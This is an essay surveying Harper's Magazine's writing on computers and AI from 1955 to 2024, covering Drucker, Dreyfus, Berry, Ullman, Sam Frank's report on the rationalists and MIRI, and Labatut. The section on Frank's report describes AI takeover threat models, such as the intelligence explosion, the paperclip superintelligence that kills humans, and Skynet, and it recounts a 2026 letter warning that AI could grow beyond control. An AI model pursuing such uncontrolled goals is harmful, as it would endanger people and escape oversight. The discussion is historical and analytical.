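# Harper's Magazine on computers, artificial intelligence and the people who fear it

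## The magazine and its essays on thinking machines, 1955 to 2002

Harper's Magazine is an American monthly of literature, politics and culture. The New York publishing house Harper & Brothers launched it in June 1850, and it has run continuously for longer than any other monthly in the United States. The November 1954 masthead still listed the firm as publisher; the nonprofit Harper's Magazine Foundation has owned the magazine since 1980. The editors sort most of what they print under fixed labels. A Report is long reporting, an Essay argues a case, Readings reprints extracts from elsewhere, and a Forum is a printed discussion among several people. Shorter features include Annotation, Findings and the statistical Harper's Index. Writers get a lot of space and may use the first person. Norman Mailer's 90,000-word account of an anti-war march in Washington filled most of the March 1968 issue,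 and Time's *First Person Singular* treated it as part of a revival of personal journalism.

Since the 1950s, Harper's has published pieces on automation, computers and artificial intelligence. Many of them practise a literary criticism of technology, in which the writer judges a machine by the language around it, the people who build it and who gains power from it, more than by technical tests. Ellen Ullman, a programmer who later wrote for the magazine, does this in a 1994 essay that she reprinted in *Life in Code* (2017). She argues that the trade phrase "user friendly" hides contempt for the user, because to make a program that will not crash, the designer has to imagine the dumbest thing a user could do and then forbid it. She is interested in what the designer has to think of users, whereas a usability test would measure how quickly they finish a task.

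### Drucker and automation

In April 1955 Harper's ran "The Promise of Automation" by Peter Drucker, the Austrian-born writer on management, as the second part of a series on America's next twenty years. Automation meant machinery that measures and corrects its own output, and Drucker supported it. According to the Drucker Forum, this instalment is the source of his remark that the one certain thing under automation is that jobs will change radically. His remedy, then and for the rest of his life, was to give people the chance to keep learning. He also expected a shortage of workers before any shortage of work, because Americans had had few children in the 1930s. If he was right, the machines would fill the gap and put few people out of work.

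Writers on the left drew other conclusions from the same factories that spring. The CIO, the federation of industrial unions, held a conference on automation in the month Drucker's piece appeared. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an account in the quarterly Dissent, reported that General Electric had cut wages from 47 per cent of its sales cost in 1947 to 36 per cent in 1952, and that in early 1954 a fifth of the workers drawing unemployment compensation had used up their benefits after 26 weeks. It added that heavy unemployment would also undermine the unions' power to press for anything else. In *Automation*, written for a Trotskyist journal, Robins (1955) pointed out that Marx already knew of the "automatic factory" and that only the scale was new.

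Drucker was talking about the whole workforce over two decades, while the unions were talking about a particular worker in the twenty-seventh week, and both were largely right. American employment grew by more than twenty million between 1955 and 1975, so there was no general collapse. But heavy industry did cut jobs, and by 1986 Drucker was warning of "severe strains" as it replaced labour with capital. *Peter Drucker and the Two Faces of Technology*, from Drucker Forum, presents that warning alongside his growing worry about the displaced workers. When the Harper's series became a book, Gambs reviewed it in *Shaping the Future* together with another book on automation. He credited both authors with a genuine concern for human values but still wanted a third book, by somebody who felt strongly about the matter.

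Drucker's cheerfulness did not depend on a high opinion of computers. In *The Manager and the Moron*, an article for the McKinsey Quarterly, Drucker (1967) compared the computer to a power station, which makes other things possible, although the money is made from the appliances. The moron of the title is the computer, which only carries out orders, so a manager has to think the orders through first.

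Harper's raised other concerns about computers in those years. In January 1961 it published Thomas Morgan's "The People-Machine", on the Simulmatics Corporation, which had simulated the American electorate on a computer for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. That September the editor's column carried the same title, *The people-machine* (1961), and the magazine's archive files it under authorship, conflict of interests and objectivity. The concern seems to have been as much about who writes about such a machine, and for whom, as about the machine itself.

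### "What Computers Can't Do"

"What Computers Can't Do", published in August 1965, is the title that best fits the magazine's later reputation. The public notice of the article at Harper's does not include an author's name and refers readers to the magazine's online archive for the full text. The article is a different work from the book that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published under the same title in 1972. Readers easily confuse the two because Dreyfus's publisher was Harper & Row, the successor to the house that founded the magazine, and because his first attack on artificial intelligence came out four months after the Harper's essay.

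In their online series *From the Archive*, the editors headed an extract from the essay "A Jangling Noise of Words". The phrase comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where it describes Babel after God scrambles the builders' speech. Judging by the heading, language, and perhaps translation, was probably among the things the author thought beyond a computer. That was a reasonable doubt in 1965, when a decade of government funding for machine translation had produced little that was useful.

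Two ideas of the British mathematician Alan Turing bear on any claim about what computers can't do. In 1936 he proved that there are questions no computer can answer, however fast it is. One is whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. If a program H could always determine this correctly, one could write a second program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. D then runs for ever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs for ever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

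No advance in hardware or training will remove this limit. But it is weak evidence that people are superior to machines, because nobody has shown that people can answer the question in every case either. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, writes in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no such argument is as widely accepted as the halting proof. Computers have also become good enough at mathematics that they proved famous open conjectures in 2026.

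The other idea is the imitation game, which Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a digital computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the three-way game with five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a humanlike character, as the person 73 per cent of the time. This shows that a program can now pass for human in a short chat. Turing hoped his game would settle more than that, and people still dispute whether it does.

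Language followed the same pattern. *If What We Say Is What We Mean*, published in The Harvard Crimson in 1968, gave the standard example of what computers could not do: tell "Time flies like an arrow" from "Fruit flies like a banana". The sentences look alike, but in the first, "flies" is the verb and "like" introduces a comparison, while in the second, "flies" is a noun and "like" is the verb. A program with a dictionary and a grammar finds both readings for both sentences, and it can also read the first as an order to time some flies. The grammar doesn't rule out the absurd readings. People rule them out because they know about time and fruit. Language models, programs that learn to continue text from large amounts of it, now routinely rule them out too.

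Chess provides the clearest record because sceptics published their claims about it. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) accepts that this was true at the time. In June 1966 Jacob Brackman mocked chess computers in The New Yorker, writing that a machine ought to manage what children and some animals can before it sends anyone off to retrain for another job. Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years* reprints the passage. In 1967 MacHack, Richard Greenblatt's program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat Dreyfus. When a Harvard Crimson reporter visited the laboratory in 1968, a plaque and a trophy stood on top of the PDP-6, the computer MacHack ran on. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Optimists also got their dates wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders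 of the field, forecast in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, disputed the reasoning behind researchers' claim that any mental performance could be programmed. They had got simple forms of intelligent behaviour out of computers, and they believed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. Dreyfus thought that belief was false. On his account, a strong chess player first notices that something on the board looks wrong or promising, and only then counts out moves. A reader takes the right sense of an ambiguous word from its setting without first listing the senses. Seymour Papert of MIT replied almost line by line in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with separate sections on chess, on context and on the supposedly "uniquely human" kinds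 of information processing. They disagreed partly about whether a machine has to do a thing the human way in order to do it, which turned out not to be necessary in chess.

The underlying difficulty was common knowledge, and not only among philosophers. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, Burck (1964) quoted the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser on how people recognise patterns. A person who sorts a jumble of impressions often cannot tell on what basis, because it is "too complex to be specified explicitly". Burck added that the researcher must nevertheless specify that basis in order to simulate it.

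The mid-century case against computers failed at that "must", which holds for a program that somebody writes out rule by rule but not for one that adjusts itself on examples. A primitive machine of the second kind already existed. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron was a bank of light sensors joined by adjustable connections to units that gave an answer. After each wrong answer the machine changed the strength of the connections, so nobody had to write down what makes a shape a square. The Perceptron could learn only simple distinctions, but its successors, with many layers and vastly more data, learned the ones that Selfridge and Neisser could not put into words. The sceptics of the 1960s were largely right about the programs they were judging, but wrong to extend their conclusion to all computers.

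Harper's was not alone, and The New Yorker was ruder. Longform's *Computers Aren't So Smart, After All* summarises Fred Hapgood's proposal in The Atlantic that people stop valuing a task once a machine can do it, so that as computers took over logic we would end up respecting only emotional understanding. The Nation was already discussing artificial brains in 1958, and Kreitner (2025), in *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI*, finds that its writers were most troubled by the thought of such brains in military hands. Enthusiasm was easy to find too. Time put computers on its cover in April 1965, and Time (2015) recalls the story's wonder and its count of 22,500 machines in a country that had about a hundred a little over a decade before. Doubting the computer was an ordinary position for a general magazine in 1965, and Harper's had published Drucker taking the opposite position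 ten years earlier.

### Home computers and the electronic hive

Once people had computers at home, the argument shifted from what the machines could do to whether a person should want one, though the older question remained. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* said that a computer could, or soon would, recognise voices, translate and make decisions, but that there were "hundreds of kinds of thinking" it could not come close to. The piece that Harper's readers remember from these years, however, has nothing to do with thinking machines.

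In September 1988 the magazine reprinted a short essay by Wendell Berry, the Kentucky farmer, poet and novelist, in its Readings section under the title "Why I Am Not Going to Buy a Computer". Berry wrote by hand, in daylight, and his wife typed the result on a Royal typewriter bought new in 1956. He did not want his writing to depend on strip-mined coal. He argued that a new tool should replace an old one only if it is cheaper, uses less energy, does clearly better work, and leaves intact whatever good already exists, including family and community. Harper's printed letters in reply, several of which said that Berry already had a labour-saving device in his wife. These correspondents were applying his own method to him by considering who does the work and who benefits. Berry answered them at length in a later essay. Their criticism does not undermine his standards for new tools, which do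 not depend on how his household divided the typing.

In the early 1980s, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck criticized such magazines in a book on artificial intelligence. They complained that the people who ought to be directing the technology to human ends lived in a dream world, served by periodicals "high in brow" and low in circulation. The New York Review of Books, one such periodical, quoted the passage in its review of the book.

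In May 1994 Harper's gave space to both sides in a pair of essays titled "The Electronic Hive". Sven Birkerts, a literary critic who feared for the solitary reading of books, wrote "Refuse It", and Kevin Kelly, executive editor of the new magazine Wired, wrote "Embrace It". Kelly described the hive as a network in which order comes from many small parts with nobody in charge. The magazine's next major essay on the mind also discussed this idea, applied to living things instead of computer networks.

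### Ullman and the living body

Ellen Ullman published "Programming the Post-Human" in Harper's in October 2002. She had begun programming in the late 1970s, according to Meis's *We Have to Demystify Code*, and had published a memoir about the work, *Close to the Machine*, in 1997. In a review of her first novel, quoted in Memex's *Ellen Ullman goes mainstream*, The New York Times called the essay "remarkable" and Ullman "a knowledgeable skeptic". Before she became a sceptic, she saw artificial intelligence as a way into questions that had belonged to the humanities, such as what consciousness is, she recalls in a passage reproduced in Mars Hill Audio's *Imagining Our Selves in the Image of Our Devices*. She adds that a society that has given up on God will look elsewhere for what animates us, and that it was going to look to computers.

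Ullman works through three answers, the oldest of which is that the mind is a program. Simon's version starts with an ant crossing a beach. The ant follows a few simple rules, and its path is intricate only because the beach is. Simon then puts a human being in the ant's place, and to make the substitution manageable he leaves out the glands and viscera and keeps only the thinking. Ullman thinks this is where the theory goes wrong, because it has no place to put the body back.

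Researchers in artificial life, a field named in the 1980s, gave up the central program. They ran many simple units under local rules and watched for order to emerge. Simulated birds, for example, form a flock because each stays near its neighbours, matches their heading and avoids collisions. This method is closer to biology and looks like a correction to the earlier approach, but some in the field concluded that life is the pattern, and that the pattern is alive whatever material it runs on. Ullman thinks this defines life by the part of it that a computer can reproduce.

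The third answer was Kismet, a mechanical head with large eyes and movable ears, brows and lips, which Cynthia Breazeal had built at MIT. It reacted to movement and tone of voice. It had internal variables representing a need for company and a need for rest, and its expression changed as they rose and fell. Visitors talked to it as they would to a baby. Sociable robots bring back the body, in a way, and also feeling, which Simon had left out. The question is whether they feel anything. Ullman had said in 1994 that a programmer can make a program act as if it understands, but she called that "a trick of the code". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had described the same intuition in *Why People Think Computers Can't* in order to attack it. He wrote that most people agree that computers do things that would require a person to think, but then insist that the computer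 is only imitating.

Ullman replies to all three that sentience belongs to a living body. She argues that it grew out of an animal's long history of keeping itself alive and the need of social mammals to know one another, and that it cannot be separated from that history and transferred to another material. Dreyfus had anticipated this argument thirty years earlier in *What Computers Can't Do*. In a chapter on the body, he traced the habit of treating the body as an obstacle to reason back to Plato and Descartes, and accused the programmers of inheriting it. The theologian Gilbert Meilaender, whom Mars Hill Audio quotes alongside Ullman, goes further and accuses the enthusiasts of contradicting themselves. They first insist that we are nothing but matter, he says, then reduce the matter to information, and end with a self that needs no body.

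The essay also contained a political claim. While writing it, Ullman told an interviewer in *Newish interview with Ellen Ullman* (2002) that the definition of "alive" and "sentient" was too important to leave to engineers, who would otherwise build whatever they could. She had already doubted in her memoir that computers are neutral tools. In a line quoted by The Society Pages, she wrote that the logic of programs "recreates the world in its own image".

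The best objection to Ullman came from Steve Talbott, a sympathetic reader who edited a newsletter critical of technology. He welcomed her account of what this research does to people's idea of themselves but, in words cited by Mars Hill Audio, could not see how she had clearly separated her view from that of the researchers she was criticising. His objection has force because Ullman accepts that sentience came about through natural processes in a physical body. If so, matter becomes sentient under certain conditions, and an engineer may ask what they are and try to supply them. The fact that evolution produced sentience one way does not show that there is no other. Dreyfus had seen this and allowed that an artificial agent with a suitable body was possible in principle. Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* challenges her view from the opposite direction, suggesting that computing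 may be fundamental to life itself, in which case "living" and "computing" are not opposites.

Meilaender's charge of contradiction does not save Ullman's argument, because a pattern that could move to other matter would still need some matter. Her remaining point is about imitation. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and a face that mimes fear is poor evidence of fear. This point has become more pressing with language models, which have no glands or evolutionary past but hold conversations that would have looked like proof of a mind in 2002. Ullman's view implies that these conversations are no evidence of sentience. If she is wrong, there is still no agreement on what such evidence would look like.

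## Sam Frank's 2015 report on the rationalists and MIRI

Sam Frank's Report *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, in the January 2015 issue of Harper's, is mainly about the rationalists, a community that grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. Rationalists try to reason better, and they worry about AI risk, the danger that an AI more capable than people kills or disempowers them. Ullman had asked whether a machine could ever feel anything, but many of the people Frank met while reporting in 2013 and 2014 thought a machine might kill everybody whether or not it felt anything. Frank was at least as interested in who would hold power in the future they were planning.

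### From Zuccotti Park to Berkeley

Frank opens his report at a February 2014 meeting in Manhattan about Ethereum, a then-unreleased system for running contracts as programs on a shared network. A volunteer describes programs that could run indefinitely because they would earn enough to cover their own costs. Someone asks about "Skynet risk", a reference to the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in *The Terminator*.

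He then goes back to October 2011, when police arrested him on the Brooklyn Bridge during an Occupy Wall Street march. Frank calls himself a democratic socialist and an introvert. He kept returning to the protesters' camp in Zuccotti Park because the people there seemed to be working out how to govern themselves without parties. The police later cleared the park.

Some months later Frank came across notes that Blake Masters, a law student, was posting from Peter Thiel's lectures at Stanford on founding companies. Thiel had co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, and in 2009 he had written that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. The lectures described founders as people who take charge of the future because nobody else will. Frank found this repellent but could not stop reading. He took up CrossFit, experimented with his diet, and tried and failed to read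 LessWrong, which seemed to him "written as if for aliens".

In June 2013, at a New York conference on living for ever, Michael Vassar started talking to Frank without introducing himself. Vassar was a former president of Yudkowsky's institute. He had left to found MetaMed, a company that researched the medical literature for individual patients, with Jaan Tallinn of Skype and $500,000 from Thiel. Harper's reported that MetaMed charged $25,000 for a literature review and up to a few hundred thousand dollars for a personalised study. Vassar wanted the company to demonstrate publicly that reason works, and said it wasn't really about medicine.

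### Yudkowsky's institute and its ideas

A month later Frank flew to Berkeley to meet Yudkowsky, who had left school before the ninth grade and taught himself. In 2000, aged twenty, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first he hoped to bring about superhuman AI sooner, but by the time Frank met him he wanted to make sure it would be safe. In 2006 he began a long series of blog posts on biased thinking, quantum mechanics and AI, which became the "Sequences" on LessWrong. From 2010 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial in which Harry is a scientist. MIRI's annual revenue first passed $1 million in 2012.

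Frank described LessWrong's readers using the site's 2013 survey, which drew 1,636 replies. The average age was 27.4, the average reported IQ was 138.2, and 88.8 per cent were men. A quarter had found the site through the Harry Potter story. Respondents put AI third among the things most likely to wipe out at least nine tenths of humanity before 2100, behind an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse.

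In Frank's account, the argument about AI starts with a program that can rewrite its own code. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, so it might soon become far more capable than we are. This is called the intelligence explosion, or "foom", as Yudkowsky puts it. Such a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the example of a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. Human bodies contain atoms that could be made into paperclips, and the goal gives the machine no reason to spare them. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody must work out how to build a "friendly" AI, one that shares our values, before an unfriendly one exists.

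That requires saying what our values are, which philosophers have not managed. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, leaves this to the machine, which would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on that. Frank doubts that even one person's will "cohere[s] or compute[s]" in this way, let alone humanity's. This is a good objection, because somebody torn between ambition and family might choose one after reading certain books and the other after reading different ones, in which case there is no single answer for the machine to find. But Frank's quotation from Yudkowsky stops at a semicolon, and the words after it restrict the proposal to the points on which the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky had therefore seen the problem, but he had not shown how much would be left for the machine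 to act on once it had set the disagreements aside.

Frank says only that researchers disagree about whether any of this is a real danger. They had no consensus that an intelligence explosion is possible, or that a team of rationalists would be the best defence against one. He attributes MIRI's support to Yudkowsky's rhetoric as much as to technical skill.

### The workshop and the mansion

The next day Frank joined a long weekend run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a group linked to MIRI that taught people to reason better. The guests at the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley included mathematicians, programmers, a scientist who studied soot, and a German student called Benja. Benja gave humanity about a 30 per cent chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion. Julia Galef, CFAR's president, told the guests they were "running rationality on human hardware".

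The ideal was to think according to Bayes's theorem, a rule for changing one's mind. The odds you should give a claim after seeing some evidence are the odds you gave it before, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. People do something like this without the arithmetic, and the workshop was meant to make them better at it.

Frank liked the rationalists' curiosity, their preference for ideas they could test, and their happiness at having met each other after years of feeling alone. He also found them insular and fixated on productivity, and noticed that almost everybody disliked talking about politics. One of his roommates, a Google scientist working on neural networks, called them the nicest people you could meet but wondered whether effective, rational people would be there at all. Vassar told Frank that real skill in argument and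 reasoning survived in about one person in three thousand, and that these people should lead the way through a cultural upheaval he expected between 2020 and 2035. Frank pressed him on the elitism of this view, but failed to get across his deeper objection that rationalism was itself "a failure of the imagination".

In January 2014 Frank attended the Day of the Idealist at a mansion in Atherton, in Silicon Valley. He writes that it was like the workshop "without the rigor". A young man in a Tesla jacket told him that nobody has a right to housing and that programmers are the people who matter. In another conversation, someone suggested that employers hire prostitutes for mathematicians to save them time in bars. When Frank's friend Courtney pointed out that some mathematicians are women, she was told that they could be the prostitutes.

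### The case against the elite

Frank sets out his full political argument only near the end, when he meets Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's young inventor, at Harvard. He first claims that the people he has been describing either distrust democracy, as Thiel does, or avoid politics, as the guests at the workshop did. Instead they trust a small group, which for Thiel is founders, for Vassar the one in three thousand, and for Yudkowsky the few who can make AI friendly. Frank writes that they all "take it on faith" that corporate capitalism will bring abundance if it is left unchecked a little longer. If they are wrong, everyone else will have given up political power for nothing.

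He sees Ethereum as a possible way out. He imagines strangers forming a mutual-aid society whose program collects dues and pays any member who is injured or loses a job. The members might add a currency with equal shares for all, then a voting system, and let in more people. Nobody would need to trust an insurer or a state, and there would be no office for the police to clear. Frank told Buterin that it seemed naïve to expect mathematics and markets to solve the problem of politics. Buterin replied that it was more naïve to trust corruptible people with concentrated power.

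The first premise conflates finding party politics upsetting at a weekend workshop with giving up on elections. The third is the weakest, at least for Yudkowsky, since Frank quotes him on AI, fiction and the Enlightenment but never on markets or government. The second premise is well supported and matters most for AI, because a plan for a few experts to decide what goals a superintelligence will pursue on everyone's behalf is political even if its proponents dislike politics. None of this affects whether AI risk is real, since an elitist group can still be right about a danger. If it is right, the question of who should deal with the danger becomes more urgent.

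### Bodies, clothes and Skynet

Frank makes his case mostly through scenes. For the interview at MIRI, he wore a T-shirt summarizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Yudkowsky asked whether to take it as a measure of Frank's ability and "start blabbing math". Eight minutes of probability and game theory followed. Frank includes none of it, but he records that Yudkowsky kept grimacing and that his heavy body "seemed slightly alien to him". He also describes Vassar's twitching eyelid, Benja's socks and sandals, and the sole coming off one of Buterin's shoes.

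*Call Them Rationalists*, by the blogger befriendjamin, best explains how Frank's account of himself affects the reader. Frank tells us early about Occupy, socialist summer camp and his failed utopian fiction, so we come to trust him as someone halfway between our world and the rationalists'. As the others get stranger, the reader judges what is normal by comparison with him. The blogger was writing from the old Rose Garden Inn, now a rationalist conference centre called Lighthaven, and reported that people there widely derided the article. Frank makes fun of himself too, but he chooses which of his own oddities to mention, and nobody else in the report can do that. Sam Kriss, who portrayed the rationalists for Harper's a decade later, also wrote in the first person.

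The Terminator supplies the title, the joke in the first scene and the last image, in which Buterin puts on mirrored sunglasses for a photograph. Frank reads the films as about collective human action in a world we already share with machines, which suits his politics but fits the AI argument much less well. He himself explains that the paperclip machine needs no malice, and a reader who remembers the report for its killer robot will remember the version of the danger that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were trying to get away from.

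### What LessWrong made of it

Rationalists discussed the report on LessWrong soon after it came out. The angriest readers said that the details about faces and bodies came close to character assassination, and one pointed out that a journalist could have done the same to Alan Turing, who had a stammer and dirty fingernails. Another complaint was that the report gave each idea a quick sketch and a one-line rebuttal and left the rest of the space to anecdotes, so a reader would remember the man who couldn't control his face.

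Others objected to the people they were grouped with. The subtitle referred to "apocalyptic libertarians", yet in LessWrong's surveys liberals were the largest group and socialists were about as common as libertarians. Frank gave the figures for reactionaries and for people who want betting markets to choose policies, who together made up five per cent of the replies, but left out the figures for liberals and socialists. One commenter thought a correction would be useless, because readers of a magazine like Harper's take liberals for granted and will notice any libertarians at all.

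Frank joined the thread and said that he had not written the headlines, though he accepted that readers would judge him by them, and that much had been cut in editing. He did not regard MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong as typical of Silicon Valley. After months among them, things that had seemed weird had come to seem more normal, but he still struggled with a community that was both universalist and elitist. Galef had responded to his description of CFAR as "overhygienic" by defending its use of hand sanitiser, but he explained that he had meant its habits of thought.

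Plenty of the commenters liked the piece, and several found it affectionate. The most interesting defence was that Frank had written a travelogue about what it felt like to arrive in a strange country, and that nobody expects a travel writer to assess the local institutions. That explains the short scenes and the dizzying number of names, but it doesn't fit very well with Frank's statement that he wanted to get readers "up to half-speed" on complicated issues. The thread opened with long excerpts from the middle of the report that left out most of the material on Occupy and Ethereum, so many people judged Frank's portrait of the rationalists without seeing the argument it was meant to support.

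### Markoff's two laboratories

Harper's printed a very different history of AI that August, in its Readings section. *The Transhuman Condition* (Markoff, 2015), an extract from the book *Machines of Loving Grace*, begins in the 1960s with two groups on one corridor at the Stanford Research Institute. One was building Shakey, a robot meant to plan its own actions, which stood still for minutes before each move. The other, under Doug Engelbart, was building software to help groups of people think together. Bill Duvall, a young programmer, got tired of the robot and joined Engelbart's group. In October 1969 he linked Engelbart's system to a computer in Los Angeles, making the first connection over the network that became the internet.

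John Markoff, a technology reporter for The New York Times, sees the same division in the industry of 2015, between engineers who want to replace people and engineers who want to assist them. Google had done both, with a search engine that pooled human judgements about web pages and a car that needed no driver. He thinks designers have a moral choice here and that companies will mostly make it based on profit. His account is more useful than Frank's report to anyone who wants to know what engineers were building, and it leaves out details of people's looks and dress. But Markoff misrepresents the people Frank had met. He says the Singularity Institute celebrates designing humans out of systems, though it had changed its name two years earlier and Yudkowsky had long been warning about unfriendly AI.

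### How the report has aged

MetaMed closed in 2015. Sarah Constantin, who was on the founding team, explains why in *Personalized Medicine For Real*. The team tried to solve too many problems at once and had too little expertise in biology. They had expected to catch doctors making obvious mistakes but almost never did, except when a patient had run short of money and moved to worse care. They did find cases where standard treatment had fallen behind the published evidence, but that work was hard to do on a large scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, the chief executive, preferred another explanation. He wrote in *The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing* that one of the company's biggest mistakes was not seeing that health care is largely about showing that one cares. Constantin's account is more convincing because it is specific and puts the fault inside the company.

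Vassar had wanted MetaMed to prove that reason works, but by the rationalists' own rule its failure proves very little. If 5 per cent of start-ups succeed and good reasoning doubles the figure to 10, the probability of failure is 90 per cent for good reasoners and 95 per cent for everyone else. Someone who had given even odds that rationalist methods help in this way should lower that probability to about 49 per cent after one failure. A commenter on LessWrong had made the same point when the company launched. Constantin's reasons for the failure are stronger evidence than the failure itself, since they show that clever outsiders overrated how often the experts are wrong.

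Leverage Research did worse. Frank had met its founder, Geoff Anders, who was teaching at the CFAR weekend and had a complete theory of the mind and a plan of nearly 300 steps that ended in an optimal world. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan describes how some of Leverage's research groups came to believe in demons, at first as a metaphor, and how the organisation split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. Brennan, who is a rationalist and interviewed ten people from groups of this kind, also discusses the Zizians, a small offshoot linked to six violent deaths. Brennan found that groups went wrong when they spent their days analysing one another's minds, and did better when they had a job to do in the outside world. CFAR avoided this problem, partly because it tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time. Frank saw both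 organisations in the same hotel and noted how grand Anders's plan was, but he gives little sign that one was more dangerous than the other.

His hopes for Ethereum were soon tested. The network started up in July 2015. The following spring, its users put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a program and gave people votes in proportion to the money they had put in. In June 2016 an attacker noticed that the program paid out money before it recorded the withdrawal. The code therefore allowed the attacker to make repeated withdrawals before the record changed, and to move about a third of the fund into an account under their own control. Ethereum's developers then published new software that in effect reversed the theft. Most of the network adopted it, but a minority refused and kept using the old version as a separate currency.

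Frank had wanted a system that needed no trusted institution, but when it mattered, a small group of trusted programmers stepped in, and it is hard to say they were wrong to. His idea of equal votes had a more basic problem, because a network that lets anyone open an account cannot easily tell a thousand members from one member with a thousand accounts. Counting coins is therefore much simpler than counting people, but it favours the rich.

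Frank's account of Thiel's circle and power has held up better. Thiel had wanted to escape politics, but in 2022 he spent more than $10 million on each of two Senate campaigns. J. D. Vance won his race and later became vice-president, while Blake Masters lost.

The biggest change since Frank's report is in the standing of the AI argument. Frank could treat it as the belief of a small institute that was good at publicity and had a few rich admirers. Eleven months after his report, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly out of the same worry. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, followed in July 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the first-day count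 of signatures, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that work. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), slightly overstates this request, because the letter asks for the means to slow down and does not say when to use them. In a personal comment beneath the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a race towards an "intelligence explosion", a phrase Frank had to explain in 2015.

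The thousand people who signed the letter build these systems, and many of them would lose money if their employers slowed down. Their signatures don't prove the argument, and the letter doesn't mention paperclips or MIRI, but it is much better evidence than Frank had in 2015 that informed people take the danger seriously. It also goes against the faith in unchecked capitalism that he attributed to Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky, since it says each company is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Frank quotes a speech from October 2013, when Congress had shut down the federal government, in which the investor Chamath Palihapitiya boasted that companies were "transcending power" and that nothing happens if the government closes. Less than thirteen years later, staff at the most powerful of those companies asked Washington for help.

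## Essays on logic, poetry and media ownership after ChatGPT, 2024 to mid-2025

Harper's published two essays on AI in July 2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. By then, most readers had heard that some people expected AI to end the world. Frank had reported on such people as an outsider. In one of the new essays, Benjamín Labatut, a Chilean author of novels about scientists, half shared their fear. In the other, Laurent Dubreuil, a professor of French and comparative literature at Cornell, was more troubled by how much human writing a machine could already reproduce.

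### Labatut and the fire altar

Labatut's "The Gods of Logic" begins with a war from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Long before the story starts, humanity destroyed its thinking machines in the Butlerian Jihad and outlawed any replacement. Herbert says little about the fighting and conveys its lessons through proverbs. (Roughly) Daily's *We ceased to be the lunatic fringe. We're now the lunatic core* reproduces long extracts from the essay, including a proverb that people handed their thinking to machines in the hope of freedom, but this only let "other men with machines" enslave them. Labatut writes that the rebels were also fighting a machinelike attitude in themselves.

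Labatut then goes back to ancient India, where priests built a brick altar for a fire ritual meant to develop a mind that could fly like a bird and conquer the skies. He writes that anyone watching from a distance would have seen "bricklayers gone mad". He finds the same frenzy in the people who build AI, the most zealous of whom expect it to make us immortal.

He starts the modern line of descent with George Boole, the English mathematician who turned reasoning into algebra in the mid-nineteenth century. In Boole's system a true statement has the value 1 and a false one 0, so "A and B" is A times B, which is 1 only when both are. In 1937 Claude Shannon showed that electrical switches follow the same rules. Two switches in a row pass current only if both are closed, and two switches side by side pass it if either is. Engineers could therefore turn any Boolean formula into a circuit, and digital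 computers consist of such circuits.

The line ends with Geoffrey Hinton, Boole's great-great-grandson and a pioneer of neural networks, who now warns that AI may displace us. Hinton says he changed his mind when he realised his field had produced an intelligence superior to ours. He adds that a trained network is a set of stored numbers, its weights, so if one computer breaks, another can run the same network. "So, we've got immortality," he says. "But it's not for us." Labatut wonders whether some unconscious part of Hinton felt chosen to finish his ancestor's work. Labatut also writes that a back injury kept Hinton from sitting for more than seventeen years, so he ate kneeling, like a monk at an altar.

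The intellectual history from Boole to Hinton is less direct than the family tree. Hinton's networks run on Shannon's circuits, but they learn from examples, as the Perceptron did, rather than reasoning by Boole's rules. For decades, Hinton's main opponents in AI were the researchers who wanted to program intelligence as logic. This difference matters because Labatut's remedy is to rely on imagination and fiction, and to become too unpredictable for logic or statistics to capture. That might work against a machine that only deduces, but it may not work against language models, which also write fiction.

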